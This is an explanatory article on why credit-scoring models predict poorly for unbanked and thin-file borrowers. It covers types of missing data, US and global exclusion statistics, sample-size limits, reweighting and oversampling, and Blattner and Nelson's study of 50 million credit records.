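# Why AI models struggle with small and missing data about people outside the financial system

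## Who is missing from financial data, and how

Credit scoring uses recorded information about a person to predict whether they will repay a loan. Lenders once relied on personal judgement, and later on scorecards that added up points. Many now use machine learning, in which a computer program works out the prediction rule from past cases. A bank that has never lent to street traders has no records of how they repay, and running a more powerful program on the same files does not add that information.

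The excluded population consists of adults who have no account at a bank or similar institution, no credit record, or too little history for an ordinary lender to score. These conditions don't always occur together. Someone can hold a savings account for twenty years and have no credit record, because a credit record covers borrowing. In the United States, a few national credit bureaus compile these records from lenders' reports. According to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025), a traditional credit file lists the number and age of a person's credit accounts, how the person uses them, whether the person makes repayments, and problems such as debts in collection, repossessions and bankruptcies. It normally omits wages, rent and savings.

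### How a lender trains a default model

Suppose a lender has 100,000 past loans, 200 of them to members of an excluded group, and 16 of those 200 borrowers (8%) defaulted. The lender puts its loans in a table with one row per loan. Most of the columns hold features, the information about an applicant that the model uses as input, such as income, existing debts, the age of the oldest credit account, and late payments in the past two years. One more column holds the label, the outcome the model is meant to predict, which here is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Lenders usually count a loan as a default once a payment is at least 90 days overdue.

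A training program then searches for a rule that turns features into a probability of default, p. In logistic regression, for a long time the industry's standard method, the rule is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

where x₁ to xₖ are the applicant's features and the b's are weights. The program starts from arbitrary weights, computes p for every loan and compares it with the label. A defaulted loan adds a penalty of −ln(p), a repaid one −ln(1 − p). So a loan with a predicted risk of 10% adds 2.30 if the borrower defaulted and only 0.11 if the borrower repaid. The program adjusts the weights until the sum of these penalties over all loans stops falling. Newer models replace the weighted sum with hundreds of small decision trees or with a neural network, but they generally keep a penalty of this sort, which needs a label in every row.

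The lender holds back some of the loans, say a fifth, and tests the finished rule on them. If the results are good enough, it applies the rule to new applicants and refuses those whose predicted risk is above a cutoff.

Nearly every such test uses two measures. One is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Among the 200 loans to the excluded group there are 16 defaulters and 184 repayers, which makes 2,944 possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer. If the model gives the defaulter the higher predicted risk in 2,208 of those pairs, the AUC for the group is 0.75.

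AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every prediction leaves the AUC unchanged, but the lender would then set aside only half the money it needs to cover its losses. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual default rates, catches this mistake. Of 1,000 loans with a predicted risk of 5%, about 50 should default. A lender can check calibration over all loans or within a group, and the results can differ. If predictions for the 200 borrowers average 5%, the model predicts 10 defaults when 16 occurred, but those six extra defaults barely change the overall default rate across 100,000 loans.

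### Four kinds of absence

A person can be absent from the lender's table in several ways, and a repair for one often does nothing for another.

In the simplest case, a person's entire row is missing from the table. The 200 borrowers in the example are the members of their group who knew of the lender, applied, and received a loan. Members who never applied have no row, so they have no blank cells for statistical methods to fill in.

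Other people have a record, but some of its values are missing. An applicant whose only credit account is a card opened four months ago has no value for "largest loan ever repaid" or "worst late payment in five years". The lender's software has to fill in these missing features, perhaps with an average, a zero or a code for "unknown". A credit record with few accounts or few years of history is called a thin file. It contains little information about repayment, even if the lender has very many other records to learn from.

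Labels are missing for people who get no loan because they can neither repay nor default. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), a statistics paper on this kind of missing data, uses data from a German bank that recorded 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169, about 4%, ended in default. The bank knew the features of the other 5,780 applicants but has no outcomes for them. *RMT-Net* (2022), which proposes a neural network for credit scoring, notes that lenders usually build their models on approved applicants and then apply them to everyone who applies. Researchers call this mismatch the selective labels problem.

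The remaining kind leaves no visible gap, because the record exists but measures the wrong thing. A woman who has paid her rent in cash, on time, for fifteen years may have a credit file that correctly shows zero accounts in good standing. That figure counts her dealings with lenders that report to a bureau, but a lender uses it to judge how reliably she pays. Bank records have the same weakness. FinDev Gateway's *What's Next for Financial Inclusion?* (2026) puts the number of idle accounts at 300 million, and a zero balance in an idle account is little evidence of how much money its owner has. Credit scores can mislead in this way too. The Federal Reserve notes that some people with low scores may be more creditworthy than those scores suggest.

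One person can face several of these problems in turn. A market trader may spend years with no record anywhere, then apply for a loan with a nearly blank credit file, then be refused, which leaves it unknown whether she would have repaid.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians also classify missing data by cause, because the cause determines whether the remaining values are a fair guide to the missing ones. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), a paper on training and evaluating credit scoring models, applies the standard classification to repayment outcomes. Here X is an applicant's features, y is the repayment outcome, and a is 1 if the lender accepted the applicant, and so eventually saw the outcome, and 0 if it did not.

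Labels are missing completely at random when P(a | X, y) = P(a), meaning the chance of seeing an outcome does not depend on the applicant. This would be true if a lender approved loans by lottery. Lenders don't ordinarily do this, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* sets the case aside for credit scoring.

Labels are missing at random when P(a | X, y) = P(a | X). The name is unfortunate, because the lender's choices may be anything but random. The condition is that the recorded features fully explain them. Suppose a scorecard alone decides who gets a loan, and every input to the scorecard is in the table. Approved applicants will then be safer on the whole than refused ones. But take only applicants with identical features, and approval carries no further information about repayment. By Bayes' rule,

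P(y | X, a = 1) = P(a = 1 | X, y) · P(y | X) / P(a = 1 | X) = P(y | X)

so the default rate among approved applicants with features X is the right rate for everyone with features X.

Labels are missing not at random when unrecorded factors tied to repayment also affect the decision, and the equality above then fails. A loan officer might turn down an applicant because he is evasive about his job. His features in the table may match those of someone she approved, yet his risk is probably higher. *Fighting Sampling Bias* gives the example of applicants with a County Court Judgment, an order by a court in England or Wales over an unpaid debt, whom staff may reject by hand even when they score well. Such outcomes are missing not at random only if the table has no column for court judgments, because with that column the recorded features would explain the refusal.

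*Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring* (2019), a French paper on using data about refused applicants, calls the harder case, in which outcomes are missing not at random, the most plausible assumption in the field, because customer advisers can draw on relevant information that never enters the recorded features. *The price of a weak shadow variable* likewise treats the German bank's missing outcomes as not at random by construction, because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. That reason seems incomplete. The bank judged applicants with a scorecard of 13 characteristics, and if an analyst had all 13 and the bank never departed from the scorecard, the outcomes would be missing at random, however strict the bank was. They are missing not at random only if something the analyst cannot see also influenced the decision. The table cannot show whether this happened,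 because the obvious check is to compare the outcomes of approved and refused applicants with the same features, and the refused ones have no outcomes.

The same three categories apply to blank features. *Logistic regression with missing responses and predictors* (2023), a review of methods for incomplete data, defines them with an indicator R that equals 1 when a value is observed, whether that value is an outcome or an input. If a software fault wipes income from a random 2% of applications, the values are missing completely at random. If a lender asks for income only on loans above $5,000 and records the size of every loan, the values are missing at random. If people with low or irregular earnings are more likely to leave the income box empty, the values are missing not at random, because the gaps depend on the missing incomes themselves. Filling those gaps with the average income of other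 applicants will make these people look better off than they are.

### How many people are missing

The World Bank's Global Findex is the main source on account ownership around the world. Its latest edition draws on surveys of about 145,000 adults in 141 economies in 2024, according to *Global Findex Database 2025*, a summary by LHoFT, Luxembourg's centre for financial technology. The World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025) reports that 1.3 billion adults have no account with a bank or other financial provider. Nearly 80% of adults have one, up from 50% in 2011. *Financial Inclusion at Record High but 1.3 Billion Still Unbanked*, a digest by BIIA, a trade association for business information companies, places 650 million of the adults without accounts in Bangladesh, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. Adults without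 accounts are also disproportionately women, poor, or people with no more than primary schooling, as The Guardian Nigeria's *Mobile money leads Nigeria's financial inclusion drive* reports from the same survey. Many do leave other kinds of records, as about 900 million of them own a mobile phone, including 530 million who own a smartphone.

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits in the United States, surveys households every two years. Its most recent results, in FDIC (2024), come from almost 30,000 households that answered in June 2023. They show that 4.2% of households, about 5.6 million, were unbanked, meaning that nobody in the household had a checking or savings account. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) reports a newer and higher figure, 6% of adults, partly because it counts an adult as unbanked if neither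 that person nor a spouse or partner has an account. A 20-year-old without an account who lives with banked parents is therefore unbanked in the Federal Reserve's figure but part of a banked household in the FDIC's. The Federal Reserve found that 21% of adults with a family income below $25,000 were unbanked, compared with 1% of those with $100,000 or more.

A bank account does not give its holder a credit history. The FDIC found that 15.7% of households had used no mainstream credit in the past year (no credit card, mortgage, car loan or other product of the kind that credit bureaus record), and it considers these households likely to have had no credit score. The share was 78.4% among unbanked households and 13.0% among banked ones, but there are so many more banked households that they make up roughly four in five of those without mainstream credit. So for most households without mainstream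 credit, a bank has a record of money coming in and going out, even though the credit bureaus have little or nothing.

People's reasons for having no bank account affect the kind of gap they leave in the data. The most common reason, cited by 42.3% of unbanked households, was too little money to meet a minimum balance. Being short of money is very likely related to repayment, so the missing rows should not be treated as missing completely at random. Meanwhile, 15.7% gave distrust of banks as their main reason, which has no such obvious connection with whether a person pays debts. The makeup of the unbanked population also changes over time. *Who Remains Unbanked in the United States and Why* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that as rising incomes shrank the unbanked share, single people and disabled people came to make up more of those who remained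 unbanked.

### How the CFPB halved its own estimate

Adults with no record at a national credit bureau are called credit invisible. Others have a record but no score, either because the record is stale, with no recent activity, or because it holds too little payment history. According to the Federal Reserve, the credit-scoring company FICO requires at least one credit account reported within the past six months and one that is at least six months old. In a report for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer lending, Michelle Kambara and Cooper Luce estimated that 7.0 million adults (2.7%) were credit invisible in December 2020 (CFPB, 2025). Another 25 million or so (9.8%) had a record but no score. Stale records accounted for 5.9% of adults and insufficient records for 3.9%. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) labels those 25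 million "thin file", a looser use of the term, since many thin files do receive a score.

The same document lowered the CFPB's estimate of credit invisible adults in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. Nobody has a list of people without credit records, so the CFPB estimates the number of credit records from a sample supplied by one bureau and subtracts it from the Census Bureau's number of adults. The original estimate was too high because real records were missing from the sample, and the CFPB counted the people they belonged to as credit invisible.

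After publishing its first estimate in 2015, the CFPB discovered that its sample, a panel of one in 48 credit records, had left out every record that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Someone whose whole file was one unpaid medical bill in collection had been counted as having no file. The CFPB had also made the opposite error by accepting records that contained only inquiries, which show that a lender looked somebody up but not that the person had used credit. Removing those records raised the credit invisible share by a percentage point, and switching to a new panel that included the omitted records then lowered it by much more.

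| Share of US adults | 2010, first published | 2010, without inquiry-only records | 2010, final revision | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record with a score | 80.7% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |
| Record without a score | 8.3% | 7.4% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| No record (credit invisible) | 11.0% | 12.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |

The share of adults with a score barely changed between the first estimate and the final one. Most of the people affected were reclassified from having no record to having one that the scoring model could not use. The difference matters to lenders because a file containing a single debt in collection provides some evidence about the applicant, most of it unfavourable, while the absence of a file provides none. The records left out of the first count were missing not at random, since what a record contained determined whether the panel included it.

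Subtraction still involves guesswork. Bureaus sometimes hold two partial files for one person, so the CFPB discards any record that disappears within the following four years as a suspected fragment. Its 2020 figure therefore required data from December 2024. Discarding a genuine file that disappeared for some other reason would overcount the credit invisible by one person.

Surveys avoid the subtraction but include few people from small groups. The FDIC's unbanked rate for American Indian or Alaska Native households was 16.3% in 2019, 6.9% in 2021 and 12.2% in 2023, and the agency attributes such jumps to the small number of these households in its sample. They make up 0.7% of US households, so a strictly proportional sample of 30,000 would include about 210 of them, close to the 200 loans the lender in the example has to learn from.

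## What happens when a model has few examples of a group

The lender with 100,000 past loans made only 200 of them to members of the excluded group, and 16 of those ended in default. Even under the generous assumption that these 200 borrowers are a random sample of their group and have complete files, their small number limits what a model can learn about the group.

### How much 200 loans can show

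The observed default rate is 8%, but another 200 borrowers from the same group might easily have produced 12 defaults, or 20. The standard error gives the typical size of this chance variation. For a default rate p observed in n loans, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 4% to 12%. If the lender loses money on borrowers whose risk is above 10%, these 200 loans can't settle whether lending to the group's average member pays.

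Solving the formula for the number of loans gives n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m², where m is the chosen margin. A margin of one percentage point requires about 2,800 loans, 14 times as many as the lender has. Because the formula squares the margin, halving the margin requires four times as many loans.

| Loans to the group | Expected defaults | 95% interval around 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 4.2% to 11.8% |
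| 800 | 64 | 6.1% to 9.9% |
| 2,800 | 224 | 7.0% to 9.0% |
| 11,300 | 904 | 7.5% to 8.5% |

The precision of a lender's estimate of a group's default rate depends more on the number of defaults than on the number of loans. When defaults are rare, the standard error as a fraction of the default rate is roughly 1/√d, where d is the number of defaults. A group with 200 loans and an 8% default rate has 16 defaults, so the standard error is about a quarter of the default rate. A safer group with 1,600 loans and a 1% default rate also has 16 defaults, so the standard error is again about a quarter of the default rate.

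Medical statisticians face the same problem with rare diseases. *Adaptive sample size determination for the development of clinical prediction models* describes their best-known rule of thumb, which is to have at least 10 events (here, defaults) for every weight a model estimates. By that rule, 16 defaults support one weight. The rule is crude because it ignores how common the event is and how strongly the features predict it. Following it does not guarantee a good model, but a credit model with 30 features, trained on these 200 loans alone, would fall far short of even this minimum.

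### Variance and overfitting

Suppose the 200 borrowers each have a true default risk of 8% and work in twenty occupations, with ten people in each. By chance alone, eight or nine occupations will probably have no defaults, and at least one will more likely than not have a default rate of 30% or higher. A decision tree that splits borrowers by occupation would predict almost no risk for some and a very high risk for others. This is overfitting, in which a model treats random noise in its training data as a real pattern. A related concept, variance, is how much a prediction would change if the lender had trained the same kind of model on a different sample from the same population.

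Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured variance in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They drew 100 random samples of 400 patients from a large synthetic dataset modelled on real ovarian tumour data, fitted the same logistic regression to each sample, and used all 100 models to predict the risk of cancer for the same 100 new patients. The standard calculation gave a minimum of 359 patients, so 400 was nominally enough, but the middle 95% of the predictions for a single patient spanned 22 percentage points on average. With samples of 10,000, the span fell to 4 points. Tree-based models varied more than logistic regression, and their variance shrank more slowly as the samples grew.

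The models' AUC hardly changed with sample size, so a lender that tracks only AUC could miss the problem. Adding data also has limits. When Barreñada and colleagues also varied the type of model, the definitions of its inputs and the hospital that supplied the data, the average span was 39 points even with 10,000 patients.

Variance falls unevenly on the people in a dataset. For logistic regression, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, write the variance of one person's predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the event) as

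x I⁻¹ xᵀ / n

where x is the person's features, n is the number of training rows, and I is a matrix that summarises how much information an average row carries about each weight. The variance shrinks in proportion to n, but it is larger for someone whose combination of features is unusual in the training data. In their calculations, a kidney-injury model built from 795 intensive-care patients would give 95% intervals averaging 13 points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients.

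*Effective sample size* (2023) expresses this variance as the number of identical patients whose average outcome would be as uncertain as the model's prediction. By that measure, a predicted risk of 8% with a standard error of five percentage points is as uncertain as an average over only about 29 identical borrowers, however many borrowers are in the lender's data.

Predicting well for everyone can therefore take far more data than getting the average right. For a model of diabetic foot ulcers with three yes-or-no predictors, Riley and colleagues put the conventional minimum at 453 people. Keeping every patient's interval within 10 points would take 9,126. The increase is driven by people with all three warning signs, who make up about 2% of the population and have a risk of about 49%. Riley and colleagues don't insist on the larger number, though, because if doctors treat anyone whose risk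 is above 6%, every risk in an interval from 28% to 70% leads to the same treatment. The same reasoning applies to the 200 loans, where an interval from 4% to 12% does little harm if the lender's cutoff is 20% but a lot if it is 8%.

### Why pooled training favours the majority

Since 200 loans are too few to train on alone, the obvious remedy is to train one model on all 100,000. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, split the average loss (the average penalty for wrong predictions) into a sum over groups, each weighted by its share. For the lender's training table this is

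average loss = 0.002 × (loss on the excluded group) + 0.998 × (loss on everyone else)

so training has very little to gain from predicting the excluded group well.

Suppose 2,000 other borrowers have the same recorded features as the 200, but only 5% of them default. The model cannot tell the two groups apart, so it must give them all the same prediction. Raising that prediction from 5% to 8% would reduce the total penalty on the excluded group by 1.6 but increase the total penalty on the other 2,000 by 14. Training settles near 5.3%, the default rate of the 2,200 combined, which understates the excluded group's risk by a third. If the excluded group were the safer one, the model would overstate its risk, and the lender would turn away good borrowers.

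A column marking membership of the group would let the model separate the two sets, but the weight on that column then depends on the group's own few rows. Rolf and colleagues work this out for a linear model in which two groups share the same feature weights and differ only by a constant. The expected squared error for group g is about

σ²(1 + 1/n_g + O(d/n))

where σ² is the noise that no model can remove, n_g is the number of rows from group g, n is the total number of rows, d is the number of features, and O(d/n) stands for a term roughly proportional to d/n. Everyone's rows help to estimate the shared weights, whereas only the group's own rows help to estimate its constant. In their experiments, small groups sometimes did worse when the features included group membership, probably because the models had so few rows from which to learn it.

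### How error falls as rows are added

Rolf and colleagues generalise this into a scaling model, a formula for how a group's error depends on the amount of data:

loss for group g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Only more rows from the group can reduce the error in the first term, while rows from anyone can reduce the error in the second. The last term, δ_g, remains however much data the lender collects, because the features lack the information needed to remove it. The exponents p and q set how fast the first two terms shrink as rows are added. Quadrupling the group's rows halves the first term if p is 0.5, but reduces it by less than 3% if p is 0.02. An earlier formula by Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) had no term for the total number of rows.

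They tested the idea on five datasets with two groups each: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions of older and younger patients, book reviews in two genres, online-course students with more and less schooling, and US census records of women and men. They kept the number of training rows fixed, varied each group's share from none to all, and fitted the formula to the results. For the animal and vehicle photographs, the number of rows from the group explained nearly everything. For the students and the census records, which most resemble a lender's table, the total number of rows had more influence. The estimated exponent on women's own rows in the census data was 0.018, so adding women's records helped almost no more than adding any other records.

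The formula also gives the mix of rows that minimises the average loss over the whole population. When groups differ only in size, a small group should supply more than its share of the rows. With p = 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply 25% of the rows, and a group that makes up 0.2% should supply about 4.3%, or 4,300 of the lender's 100,000 loans. So collecting extra loans from the small group may benefit the average borrower too.

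Using the formula to plan data collection is harder. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. That mix gave a lower error on the worse-served genre than either equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall error. But across ten repetitions with a new sample of 40,000, the share the formula gave for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%. A lender with 200 loans would have far less data to fit the formula to.

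### Does the balance of groups matter?

*Representation Matters* supports the common view that the mix of training data largely determines how well a model serves each group. Of the factors tested, the mix had the most consistent influence on accuracy. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that the effect varies enormously. They trained models on a random part of a dataset, then continued training them on 11 versions of the remaining data. Across these versions, one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while the total amount of data stayed fixed. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the people or items in four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, skin lesions and online comments.

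Some groups gained nothing from making up a larger share of the further training data. The X-ray model was as accurate on older patients when this training included none of them as when it included only them. But the skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its further training left that source out. Across the datasets, three familiar explanations did not account for which groups gained most: scarcity in the original training data, poor initial performance, and lopsided outcomes. The last two did closely fit the results for the online comments.

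The explanation they propose concerns the network's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for an input just before its final prediction. If two groups with the same outcome have similar representations, rows from one can stand in for rows from the other. They measure the separation with total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap, and prove that if the distance is at most ε, then

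|change in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|

when only the mix of groups changes. In the experiments, greater separation went with greater sensitivity to the mix. The digits show why. A model that sorts digits into odd and even handles red and green digits alike, so it can learn from one colour and work on the other. It cannot learn from digits below five how to classify a seven. In a further test, a training penalty that pushed the groups' representations together removed the sensitivity, but overall accuracy fell from 79% to 74%, which makes it a poor remedy in practice.

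The two papers also disagree about the formula. Alloula and colleagues fitted Rolf's scaling model to their own results and got unstable estimates, so they use straight lines instead. They suspect the model works only when every group gains from a larger share, as happened in Rolf's data. The papers seem to me to disagree less on substance, because the curve for women's own rows in Rolf's census data is nearly flat, which fits the kind of group that Alloula and colleagues describe. Alloula and colleagues' result also does little to justify a lender ignoring a small group. The effects of a group's share were about twice as steep when that share was close to 0% or 100%, and roughly ten times steeper in models trained from scratch. Estimates of the separation itself come out too high when there are few rows, and none of their datasets is a table of loans.

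Adding records from another source can also cause problems, because the new people may differ from those in the original data. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care records from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another, and repeated this across 12 hospitals. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost every addition reduced it for patients in the remaining category. They found no statistically significant link between how much a group's share of the records rose and how much its accuracy changed. Accuracy did fall where a model's average prediction for a group moved away from the group's true rate, and adding data and then recalibrating the predictions gave the best results. A lender that buys another lender's records on street traders is likely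 to have the same problem if those traders default at a different rate.

### Reweighting, oversampling and worst-group training

A lender that can't get more loans can still change how training uses the ones it has.

**Reweighting** multiplies each row's penalty by a weight. In importance weighting, the weight is the group's share of the population the lender wants to serve, divided by its share of the training rows. If the excluded group makes up 10% of that population and 0.2% of the loans, each of its loans gets a weight of 50. In the earlier example, where the model cannot tell the group's 200 borrowers apart from 2,000 others, reweighting raises the prediction for all of them from 5.3% to about 7.5%. If the group's true risk is 8%, its predictions improve, but those for the 2,000, whose risk is 5%, get worse. The group has only 16 defaults, so the interval for its risk runs from 4% to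 12%, and counting each default 50 times does not narrow it. If the group's true risk is 5% and the lender happened to see a few extra defaults, reweighting makes the predictions worse for everybody.

In Rolf's experiments, importance weighting barely changed the results for the census and student data and made them worse for the book reviews. Reweighting and similar methods helped most when a group made up a very small share of the rows, but even then they helped less than a better mix of real data. Giving a thin credit file more weight also doesn't add information to it, which is one reason reweighting fails to close the gap in credit score accuracy.

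Another version, devised by Kamiran and Calders, weights rows by group and outcome together:

weight = (group's share × outcome's share) / (share of rows with both)

If 4% of all the lender's loans default, each defaulter in the excluded group gets a weight of 0.002 × 0.04 / 0.00016 = 0.5, and each repayer about 1.04. The group's weighted default rate becomes 4%, the same as the overall rate, so the model learns to treat a group with an 8% default rate as average risk.

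Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested this reweighting in 3,000 rounds of simulated data in *Reweighting is not Harmless*. When a group made up 20% of the rows and had a true event rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else, reweighting raised the share of its events that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the groups narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from worse results for the small group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in all six types of model they tried. For a small group with a lower event rate, the same method cut the share of missed events by 11 points. They add that it may correct an error where the records undercount a group's events.

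**Oversampling** adds rows for a small group or a rare outcome. Simple oversampling copies existing rows. The copies carry no new information, as Tan and colleagues point out, and they encourage overfitting. In credit scoring the scarce rows are usually defaulters, typically under 10% of borrowers according to *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), and the usual tool is SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique). SMOTE picks two defaulters with similar features and creates an artificial one at a random point between them. A related method, ADASYN, creates more artificial defaulters where real ones are hardest to tell from repayers. With 16 real defaulters, every artificial one SMOTE creates lies on a line between two of the 16. This can smooth a jagged decision rule, but if the 16 are unrepresentative, the artificial ones will be too.

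*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) reports that adding artificial rows helped in simulations, including some that shrank a group from 3,000 rows to 60. All the methods in its main comparison improved accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups compared with training on the raw data. However, simulated groups may be easier to imitate than real borrowers.

Changing the share of defaulters also distorts the predicted risks. If a lender discards repaid loans until defaulters make up half of the rows, a borrower whose true risk is 8% can get a predicted risk of 50%. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that SMOTE harmed calibration only slightly, while discarding rows at random harmed it much more, and the damage grew as the outcome became rarer. A simple formula can correct the distortion from discarding rows, but not from SMOTE, which changes what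 defaulters look like as well as how many there are.

**Worst-group training**, or group distributionally robust optimisation, trains a model to reduce the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Each training step computes the average loss for every group, gives more weight to the group with the highest loss, and adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss. On the photographs and skin lesions, Rolf and colleagues found that this lowered the losses of individual groups more than importance weighting did, and sometimes lowered the overall loss too. It helps when the worst-off group has a learnable pattern that the majority's rows have outweighed in training.

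A high loss can also mean that a group is harder to predict. If the model knew nothing about individuals and gave each group its correct average risk, the loss per loan would be 0.28 for a group with an 8% default rate and 0.17 for one with 4%. Worst-group training would keep giving the first group extra weight even though there was nothing left to learn about it, and would fit the model to chance patterns in its 200 loans. A large neural network has the opposite problem because it can fit all 200 loans exactly. The group's training loss then drops to almost zero, and the method stops giving it extra weight.

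Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove a limit on all such methods. They consider a rare and a common outcome, assume only that the distribution of the features is smooth, and measure error on equal numbers of both outcomes. In the worst case, the error of any method exceeds that of the best possible rule by at least 1/(600 n_min^(1/3)), where n_min is the number of rows with the rare outcome. This bound is small, but adding rows with the common outcome does not lower it, and halving it takes eight times as many rows with the rare outcome. A similar limit holds for a small group whose features barely overlap with the majority's, though the majority's rows can help when the overlap is large.

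The theorem helps explain why undersampling, which discards majority rows until the groups are equal in size, works surprisingly well. Chatterji and colleagues collected results from earlier benchmarks. On a set of celebrity photographs, undersampling discarded 97% of the training data, yet its accuracy on the worst-served group was 85.6%, against 86.9% for the best method that used all the data. On a language task called MultiNLI, though, undersampling reached only 68.9% against 78.0%, so the discarded rows evidently contained information that improved predictions for the smallest group.

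## Why thin credit files predict poorly even in very large datasets

Suppose the lender now has 20 million past loans to members of the excluded group, and every borrower's file showed only one credit card, opened four months earlier, with no late payments. Half of the borrowers had a true default risk of 2% and the other half 14%, but nothing in the files showed which half a borrower was in.

Suppose 20 million borrowers have identical thin credit files, and half have a 2% risk of default while the other half have a 14% risk. The lender's best prediction for each of them is 8%. With only 200 of these loans, the 95% interval around that figure would run from about 4% to 12%. With all 20 million, it extends only about a hundredth of a percentage point either way, but the prediction is still 8% for everybody. A lender with a 10% cutoff approves them all, including the half whose risk is 14%,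 while a lender with a 5% cutoff refuses them all, including the half whose risk is 2%. The AUC among these borrowers is 0.5, and adding more loans of the same kind won't change it.

With more rows, a lender can estimate the average outcome more precisely for people whose files look alike, but it needs more information about each person to tell them apart. In the scaling model of Rolf and colleagues, the term δ_g is the error that remains however many rows are added. A column recording fifteen years of rent payments might reduce that error.

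### Evidence from 50 million credit records

Real files vary more than the ones in this example, so the practical question is how much thin files reduce accuracy. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. The credit bureau TransUnion supplied the records and an estimate of each person's income, and the researchers inferred race by matching the records to marketing data. They checked how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default in the two years after someone applied for a mortgage.

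People refused a mortgage have none to default on, so Blattner and Nelson looked at whether applicants, approved or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on other borrowing, such as credit cards and car loans. About 91% of the refused applicants had some credit product.

Default on other loans is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, whose outcomes on both kinds of loan are visible, 42% of those who defaulted on another loan also fell behind on the mortgage, and only 35% of those who fell behind on the mortgage had defaulted on another loan. *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*, a plain-language account from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, overstates this link when it describes the other loans as correlating "very closely" with mortgage default. Blattner and Nelson also used a different method to estimate mortgage default itself for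 refused applicants, and reached a similar conclusion about the scores.

The credit score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. This means that when one defaulter was compared with one repayer, the score ranked the defaulter as the safer borrower about 14% of the time among non-minority applicants and about 20% of the time among minority applicants. The AUC was 0.787 for applicants in the bottom quarter of estimated income and 0.868 for everyone else. Blattner and Nelson got essentially the same results when they tested the score on equal numbers from each group.

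### Why better models did not close the gap

A gap in accuracy between groups can come from the model or the data. If training on everyone's data together has favoured the majority, training a separate model for each group or giving more weight to the smaller group's rows should help. Changing the model will do little if the files of minority and low-income applicants contain less information about repayment.

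To find out which explanation was right, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 features from each credit report. About 23% of the applicants, roughly 84,000 people, belonged to a minority, compared with the 200 borrowers in the lender's table. The table below gives the AUC for XGBoost, a model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, on applicants not used in training.

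| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
| One XGBoost model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| A separate model for each group | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| One model, groups reweighted to equal size | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

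XGBoost with 219 features was clearly more accurate than the commercial score for every group, but it narrowed the gaps between groups only a little. Separate models and reweighting did not narrow them much further. Random forests and a logistic regression with 35 features gave similar results.

In something close to a direct test of how much extra rows help, researchers cut the non-minority training sample to the size of the minority one, removing roughly 200,000 rows, and retrained the non-minority model. Its AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.884. By comparison, VantageScore had an AUC of 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. That difference is more than 40 times the loss from removing the rows, though having more accounts may not explain all of it, because people with many accounts also differ from people with few in other ways.

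A separate model for each group would add nothing if a flexible single model had already inferred group membership from other features and treated the groups differently. Blattner and Nelson consider this unlikely. Logistic regression predicts group membership less well than XGBoost does, so it should have gained more from separate models, but it did not. The separate models also relied on much the same features, with much the same effects. Late payments and high balances seem to predict default in a similar way for both groups.

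### What makes a file uninformative

A credit file can predict poorly because it has few accounts or because it records a past default. VantageScore had an AUC of 0.82 among applicants with no late payments on file and 0.72 among those who had once been 90 days overdue. Applicants without a mortgage on file were also harder to rank.

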